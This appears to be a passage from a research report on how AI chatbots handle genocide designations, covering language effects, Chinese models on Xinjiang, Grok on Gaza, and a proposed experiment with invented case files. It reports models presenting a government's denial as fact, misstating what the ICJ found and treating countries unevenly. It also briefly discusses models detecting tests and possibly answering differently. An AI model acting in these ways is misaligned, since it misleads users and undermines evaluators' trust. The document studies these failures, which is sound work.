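Claude made a subtler error in Khmer, saying that "genocide" was not entirely correct because the Khmer Rouge had not set out to kill a specific ethnic group. Most of the victims were ethnic Khmer, and the UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia did not treat their deaths as genocide. But the tribunal did find genocide against the Vietnamese and the Cham, a mostly Muslim minority. An accurate answer would be "yes" for those groups and "no" for most of the dead, which the format did not allow. The published answer key gives "no" as the correct answer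 on genocide against the Vietnamese. This contradicts the tribunal's finding and a footnote in the same paper, and may be a misprint.

Scarce training text probably explains much of the trouble with Khmer, which accounts for about 0.12 percent of web content. But it can't explain every language effect. Ukrainian accounts for only 0.44 percent, yet the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports a September 2023 audit of Bing Chat, Bard and ChatGPT on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Bard was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in Ukrainian or English, although Russian is far more common online than Ukrainian. Those products no longer exist in that form, so the result is weak evidence of what users see today.

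The language of a prompt can also change which side a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) translated questions about seven international disputes into the languages of both sides. The models' positions reversed between the two languages in 36.7 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

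None of these disputes was about whether a genocide took place. The evidence is weaker for questions about what happened than for disputes over who is right or who owns territory, where a model has to choose a side.

The script in which a question is written can also affect a model's answer. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, with its answers in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its examples of censorship bias include a pair of answers to the request "Tell me about the Uyghur people". The comparison is useful because the two scripts largely represent the same language, but the mainland government censors much more of the text written in Simplified Chinese.

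### Chinese models on Xinjiang

Alali and colleagues put 24 political issues to nine models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and an unspecified version of DeepSeek. One question was whether China is committing human rights violations in Xinjiang. Eight models answered that it is in all three wordings of the question, while DeepSeek answered each time that it is not.

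The question did not mention genocide, and violating Uyghurs' rights does not require an intent to destroy them as a group. The eight positive answers therefore don't establish agreement with Pompeo's determination. The determination may not have influenced them either, because evidence of mass detention comes from many sources besides the US government.

DeepSeek's answer reads like an official statement. It said that China respects human rights and that "any allegations of violations are unfounded and often politically motivated". The model presented a government's denial as fact, when attributing the claim to Beijing would have been accurate.

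The researchers also tested whether they could change a model's position by giving it an opposing argument, giving it arguments for both sides, reversing the question or translating it. They conclude that DeepSeek consistently supports China's government, but their detailed results are more mixed. On Xinjiang, DeepSeek's default answer clearly favoured Beijing, but two of the four methods changed its position. Reversing the question did not change its position on any of the 24 issues.

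The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested models more broadly, putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside China. The Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, refused to answer more often than models such as GPT-4o, and were more often inaccurate when they did answer. Users are less likely to notice an inaccuracy than a refusal, because a fluent false answer gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

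*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes both behaviours in a test of more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often. Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers and in one dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". The answers were almost identical in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, whereas Alali and colleagues found that language affected the answers. The results may differ because a developer's restrictions apply in every language, while the balance of training text varies between languages.

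Some evidence suggests that Qwen3 has such restrictions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that the China Media Project got the model to produce rules for answering questions about China, including "Avoid any negative or critical statements". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutrality. A model's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but this one matches how Qwen answered.

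Some refusals come from the website rather than the model. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) put 50 questions in English to the free web versions of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek declined six, including questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. Several times, it began an answer, but the website then deleted the text and suggested another topic.

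One of their questions was "Are the Uyghurs suffering a quiet genocide?" DeepSeek answered it, but when the researchers asked DeepSeek to compare its answer with ChatGPT's, the website blocked the request, apparently because of something in ChatGPT's text. The paper doesn't print either answer, so readers can't tell whether the models mentioned the US determination. The blocked request does show that an audit done through a website may measure the site's filter as well as the model. Alali and colleagues avoided this problem by using DeepSeek's programming interface.

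### When the question supplies the label

Pacheco and colleagues also asked, "Who caused the Armenian genocide?" ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave almost the same answer, naming the Ottoman Empire under the government of the Committee of Union and Progress. Both used the word "genocide" without attribution or qualification.

The US Congress recognised the Armenian genocide in 2019, while China has never done so. If each model had followed its own country's position, DeepSeek might have avoided the word "genocide" or called the matter disputed. It did neither, which is slight evidence that a missing designation at home doesn't stop a model from describing a well-documented genocide as one. The evidence is only slight because the question already used the label, and a model can repeat a user's word even if it wouldn't tend to choose it. "What happened to the Armenians in 1915?" would have been a better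 test. The researchers also asked each question only once.

The two models differed more when the question contained one government's preferred term. When asked whether the war in Ukraine was a Russian "special operation", both attributed the phrase to Russia. ChatGPT then cited the United Nations and NATO to support calling it an invasion. DeepSeek wrote that Ukraine and much of the world considered Russia's actions unlawful aggression, but it also gave China's official position without being asked. The choice of whom to quote changed the impression each answer gave, even where the models agreed on the basic facts, as it does when an answer lists governments' views on genocide.

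Models depart from the factual account of an event much more often when users ask for a particular version of history. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events and wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-32B, Mistral 7B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all from 2024 or 2025. With neutral prompts, 11 to 32 percent of responses failed to match the factual account, depending on the model. When the prompt pushed for the revisionist account, the range was 81 to 97 percent.

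Outright denial was rare under neutral prompts. Among the GPT-4.1-mini responses that failed to match the factual account, less than 1 percent were outright denials, while more than half left out or softened the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a response that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A yes-or-no audit could miss such a response because it contains no explicit denial. Failures were more common in museum labels and social media posts than in fact checks.

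This study's scoring rules suit the question of designations better than requiring a "yes" or "no" would. Three other models judged the responses, and their instructions let a response pass without the official label if it described the event accurately. For example, it could use "artificial famine" instead of "Holodomor". But the researchers wrote the reference accounts without professional historians. They also left out Turkey, so the study doesn't cover the best-known case of state-sponsored genocide denial.

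### Identical facts, different countries

Answers about Xinjiang and Gaza may differ because the evidence differs. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fictional scenarios in which the two countries swap roles. In one version, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the other, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians, with the same place, year and number of casualties. The model must then classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one of the two countries.

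The study, published in August 2026, covers several models released that year, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of answers and scored how differently they treated the two countries, from 0 (no difference) to 15. The main country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The control pairs were invented countries or calm neighbours such as Sweden and Norway.

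| Model | Developer's base | Average score, countries in conflict or tension | Average score, control countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Europe | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
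| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

The control scores matter because a model rarely writes the same answer twice. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, has a high score for countries in conflict mainly because it is inconsistent about all countries. The last column better measures how much the names of countries in conflict affected the answers. By that measure, every model treated countries in conflict less evenly than the controls, and the three Chinese models were the least even. The two Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China.

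Qwen's answers were uneven largely because it answered one version of a pair and rejected the premise of the other, for example by saying that the events had not happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22 percent of the main pairs. Counting only the pairs where it accepted both premises lowered its average score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its control score.

Some of these rejections may reflect the fact that Russia invaded Ukraine, which makes a scenario with Ukraine as the aggressor less plausible. That background should affect the starting probability that a real accusation is true. But the scenarios gave the facts, and the legal classification of a bombing shouldn't depend on who is more likely to have carried it out.

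A model that treats countries unevenly might treat designations unevenly too, accepting an accusation against one country and questioning an equally well-supported one against its rival. Abboud and colleagues did not test this, since their scenarios contained no official declarations. Only 6 of the 61 scenario templates concerned genocide, so the averages mostly reflect how models handle war crimes and crimes against humanity. The scores in the table show the size of a difference but not which country benefited.

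### Grok on Gaza in August 2025

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot Grok after it told users that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. The answers probably came from Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. Grok had first called the war a genocide in March, according to The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025).

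In the answers that the press quoted, Grok cited the ICJ, UN reports of deliberate starvation, Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, but no government's designation. Amnesty and B'Tselem had each concluded that Israel was committing genocide, so Grok could fairly cite them for that claim, but their conclusions did not establish that the United States was committing genocide too. The UN reports were evidence of a possible genocidal act, but not by themselves of genocidal intent.

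Grok overstated what the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had found. One reply, quoted in Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post*, said that "ICJ findings" substantiated the accusation of genocide in Gaza. Another referred to "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide". The court's order of 26 January 2024 concerned emergency measures while the case continued. It held that the Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to that right. The court had not found that Israel was committing genocide. Nor had it decided that the claim was plausible, as Joan Donoghue, its president at the time of the order, later told the BBC.

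After the suspension, Grok answered more cautiously that the ICJ had found a "plausible" risk of genocide but that intent was unproven, and concluded "war crimes likely", according to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025). This was closer to the ICJ's order but combined two separate findings. The court had used "plausible" for the right to protection and "real and imminent" for the risk of harm to that right. Grok's answer was correct that no court had established intent, but a reader could take this to mean that a court had found the evidence insufficient. The ICJ had not yet considered the question, and a month later a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had acted with genocidal intent.

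The evidence on Gaza hardly changed over those few days, so new evidence doesn't explain why Grok's answer changed. xAI might have altered Grok's instructions, or the wording might have varied by chance, as it often does with chatbots. Grok's explanations of the suspension don't help, because they contradicted one another. One reply blamed an automated hate-speech flag, and another accused Elon Musk of "censoring me" (Taipei Times, 2025). Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

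## How to test which treatment a model uses

Outsiders couldn't tell why Grok's answers on Gaza changed, but an experimenter can give a model two prompts that are identical except that one includes a government's designation. A consistent difference between the answers must then come from the designation. Nobody is known to have run the experiment proposed below, but it combines methods that researchers have already used on other questions.

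In the closest study, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment on 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. GPT-4o is an old model, so the result may not hold for current ones, but the method can show which details of a legal file affect a model's decisions.

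### The case files

The experimenters write short case files about atrocities in invented countries, so a model can't already know the answer. In one file, the army of Velmora kills 4,000 members of the Ilveni minority and burns 60 villages after Ilveni rebels attack police posts. Soldiers let some refugee convoys reach the border and fire on others. The question always takes the form "Did Velmora's army commit genocide against the Ilveni?"

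The evidence of intent in each file has to be mixed. If a model already answers "yes" 98 percent of the time, a designation can hardly raise that figure, so the experimenters should try out each file first and rewrite the one-sided ones. Lawyers should check that both answers are defensible. Abboud and colleagues wrote their scenarios with help from researchers in international law and set them in the future so that they couldn't match real events. They also tested telling models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, which made the models that often rejected a scenario's premise more even-handed. The experimenters should take all three precautions with the proposed files.

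The experimenters then produce six versions of each file. One has no official statement, and each of the others ends with one of these sentences:

- **Irrelevant statement:** "On 3 March 2033 Karsund's foreign minister declared that student visas would be free."
- **Executive determination:** "On 3 March 2033 Karsund's foreign minister declared that Velmora's army had committed genocide against the Ilveni."
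- **Parliamentary recognition:** the same declaration, by a vote of Karsund's parliament.
- **Denial:** a declaration by Velmora's foreign minister that no genocide took place.
- **Judicial finding:** a ruling by an international court, after hearing both sides, that Velmora's army committed genocide.

None of the sentences adds a fact about the killings. The verb for the governments and the parliament is always "declare", which is more neutral than "determine" or "recognise". The main comparison is with the irrelevant statement, because any extra sentence can change an answer. Abboud and colleagues found that a model's answers differed considerably when they reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt.

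All six versions of the file, including the one without a statement, also have to describe Karsund as either Velmora's ally or its rival. Otherwise a model might react to learning that Velmora has a powerful enemy, and the experimenters would mistake that for a reaction to the designation. They should also swap the two countries' names in half the files, as in Poli-Bias, in case one name sounds more trustworthy.

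In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied motives in a similar way. Their models read recommendations from people who differed in how close they were to the listener and in how much they earned for the recommendation, from nothing to $1,000. The larger models without built-in reasoning weighed the recommendations much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. So some models can take a speaker's interests into account, at least in simple stories.

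### What each treatment predicts

The main measure is the share of "yes" answers with the designation minus the share with the irrelevant statement. It resembles the source preference metric but works on free-text answers.

| Added statement | Used as evidence | Treated as political opinion | Reported as a diplomatic fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation by an ally of the accused | "Yes" answers rise | No change, and the answer calls the statement political | No change, and the answer says who made the statement |
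| Designation by a rival | "Yes" answers rise less | As above | As above |
| Denial by the accused state | Little or no fall | As above | As above |
| Judicial finding | "Yes" answers rise | "Yes" answers rise | "Yes" answers rise |

A model that uses designations as evidence should respond more to a designation by an ally of the accused government, which has no interest in making the accusation, than to one by a rival. It should also respond more to the foreign minister's designation than to parliament's. It should respond very little to the accused government's denial, because accused governments deny genocide whether or not they committed it.

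The judicial finding is a check on the experiment, because all three treatments allow a model to rely on a court that heard both sides. If the court's ruling doesn't change a model's verdict, the files or the question are probably flawed, and the model's lack of response to a foreign minister's statement isn't evidence of which treatment it uses.

Neither the political-opinion treatment nor the diplomatic one changes the verdict, so experimenters have to read how the answer describes the designation to tell them apart. A model may also attribute the designation carefully and never cite it as a reason, yet still answer "yes" more often when it is present. A user who saw only one such answer couldn't notice the influence.

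Experimenters should ask, in separate conversations, for the probability of genocide rather than count "yes" answers, because a model may answer "yes" every time whether it is 70 or 90 percent confident. A rise from 50 to 60 percent would imply that the model gave the designation a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

### The withdrawal test

In the next version of the file, Karsund withdraws its designation. The file keeps the foreign minister's declaration and adds, "In June 2034 a new government withdrew the declaration. It said that it wanted a trade agreement with Velmora and had not reviewed the evidence."

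The withdrawal adds no information about the killings. A model that used the declaration as evidence should keep most of the increase in "yes" answers, though it might give Karsund's statements slightly less weight because trade affects them. The verdict should not change under either the political-opinion or the diplomatic treatment, but under the diplomatic treatment the answer should report both the declaration and its withdrawal.

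If "yes" answers rise after the declaration and fall all the way back after the withdrawal, the model is probably following Karsund's current position, which none of the three treatments justifies.

In a second version, the new government instead withdraws the designation because it found that its predecessor's refugee interviews were unreliable. A model that uses designations as evidence should then reverse most of the increase. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model responds to the reason for a withdrawal or just to the withdrawal.

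The withdrawal mentions the declaration a second time, which could distort the test, because Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim made models favour it. The file in which the declaration still stands should therefore mention it twice too, for instance by adding that Karsund reprinted it in a yearbook.

### Coding the answers

Two people code each sampled answer separately, without being told which version of the file produced it, though they can often guess.

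| Item | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes, probably yes, undecided, probably no, no, refusal |
| Mentions the official statement | Yes, no |
| Attributes the statement | Always, sometimes, never |
| Gives the statement as a reason for the verdict | Yes, no |
| Calls the statement political | Yes, no |

"Yes" and "probably yes" both count as "yes" in the main measure. The coders keep "undecided" and refusals separate from "no", because leaving the question open doesn't clear the accused. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of models under pressure from users, likewise records hedges and refusals separately from full concessions. Pradhan and Goley found that a model can criticise a source and still rely on it, so the last two items need separate codes.

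Suppose a model gives this invented answer to the file in which Karsund is a rival:

> "Probably. Karsund's foreign minister declared in March 2033 that this was genocide, but Karsund is Velmora's rival and had political reasons to say so. The stronger evidence is that soldiers fired on families who were already leaving."

The coders would record the verdict as "probably yes." The answer mentions the declaration, always attributes it and calls it political, but doesn't give it as a reason. Taken alone, the answer fits the political-opinion treatment. But if the same model answered "yes" 65 percent of the time when this file included the declaration and 50 percent of the time when it didn't, the declaration would still be influencing the verdict.

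Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

In a simplified example with three verdict codes, suppose each coder enters "yes" for 40 percent of answers, "undecided" for 40 percent and "no" for 20 percent. They would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2², or 36 percent, of answers. If they actually agree on 88 percent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.81. The two people who checked answers for Abboud and colleagues reached 0.75 on a harder, graded task, so 0.75 is a reasonable minimum here. The coders should calculate kappa for each item, since good agreement on verdicts could hide poor agreement on what counts as political.

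Two people can't code tens of thousands of answers, but they could code several hundred, drawn from every version of the files, and have a model code the rest once it agrees with them well enough. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, reported a kappa of 0.866 between the agreed human labels and a model's. The coding model should come from a different developer than the model under test, so that it doesn't favour its own family's answers.

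### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose a model answers "yes" 50 percent of the time with the irrelevant statement, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 60 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply to model evaluations, gives the number of independent answers per condition:

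*n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 388*

The 0.55 is the average of the two proportions, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance.

Ten answers to the same file aren't independent, however. A file with slightly stronger evidence of intent will tend to produce "yes" every time. The design effect measures how many more answers this makes necessary:

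*design effect = 1 + (answers per file − 1) × within-file correlation*

With ten answers per file and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The experiment then needs about 1,440 answers per condition, from 144 files. Collecting more answers per file helps very little, because even with 100 answers per file the experiment would still need 120 files.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and it may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured 0.258 for whether chatbots named an individual when asked to recommend a professional, but those answers came from four different models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on a balanced set of items when each of seven models made the same yes-or-no judgement ten times.

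| Within-file correlation | Design effect | Files | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 39 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 144 | 1,440 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 214 | 2,140 |
| 0.93 | 9.4 | 364 | 3,640 |

These figures are for conditions that use different files. In the proposed design, every file appears in every condition, so the experimenters can compare each file with itself, which removes much of the variation between files. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this kind of comparison. If the within-file correlation is 0.3 and the files' tendencies to produce "yes" have a correlation of 0.8 between the two conditions, about 50 files would be enough to detect the 10-point rise, and 144 files could detect a rise of about 6 points. A pilot would show whether 0.8 is realistic.

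Two of the predictions need more data. Comparing an ally's designation with a rival's means comparing two rises, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a 5-point difference between the rises takes about eight times as many answers per condition as detecting a single 10-point rise.

The political-opinion and diplomatic treatments predict no change, but failing to find a change doesn't prove there was none. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance how small a change counts as none, a step that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses. Under the assumptions above, showing that a designation changes the "yes" share by less than 5 points would take about 220 files.

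The main experiment uses 144 files, six statements and two relationships, with ten answers for each combination. This requires 17,280 answers per model, which most research groups can afford. Writing 144 different files is harder, and rewording a smaller set wouldn't help much because reworded files produce similar answers.

### Threats to the result

Models may recognise that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. Because the models were asked directly, the results don't show that they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour.

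Invented countries make a test especially easy to recognise. A model that recognises one might answer more cautiously and ignore a designation it would rely on in ordinary use. This caution would probably affect every version of a file similarly, so it is more likely to hide a difference between versions than to create one. The experimenters could present some files as a user's notes for an essay or a novel, then ask the model in a new conversation whether the exchange looked like a test. If designations have less effect in the files it identifies as tests, the overall result probably understates their effect in ordinary use.

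The results may also not carry over to famous cases, because a model knows far more about them than the single page it has on Velmora. Sensitivity to motives may not carry over to realistic text. When Wu and colleagues replaced their simple stories with 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlation between language models' judgements and a rational model's predictions fell from roughly 0.8–0.9 to below 0.2. A model might therefore discount a rival's designation in a tidy case file but miss the rivalry in a long news article.

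A follow-up could use real but little-known atrocities and give the model search results with or without the page announcing the designation. This would still test only how a model uses text it is given. To study how training text influences a model, researchers would have to train copies of an open model on invented news stories, some with the designation and some without, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

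One-word answers need no coders, but they leave out attribution. A model that would have written "Karsund calls it genocide, but the evidence of intent is mixed" has to choose "yes" or "no". These answers could still show whether a designation affects the verdict, but they couldn't distinguish a model that dismisses the designation as political from one that reports it as a diplomatic fact.
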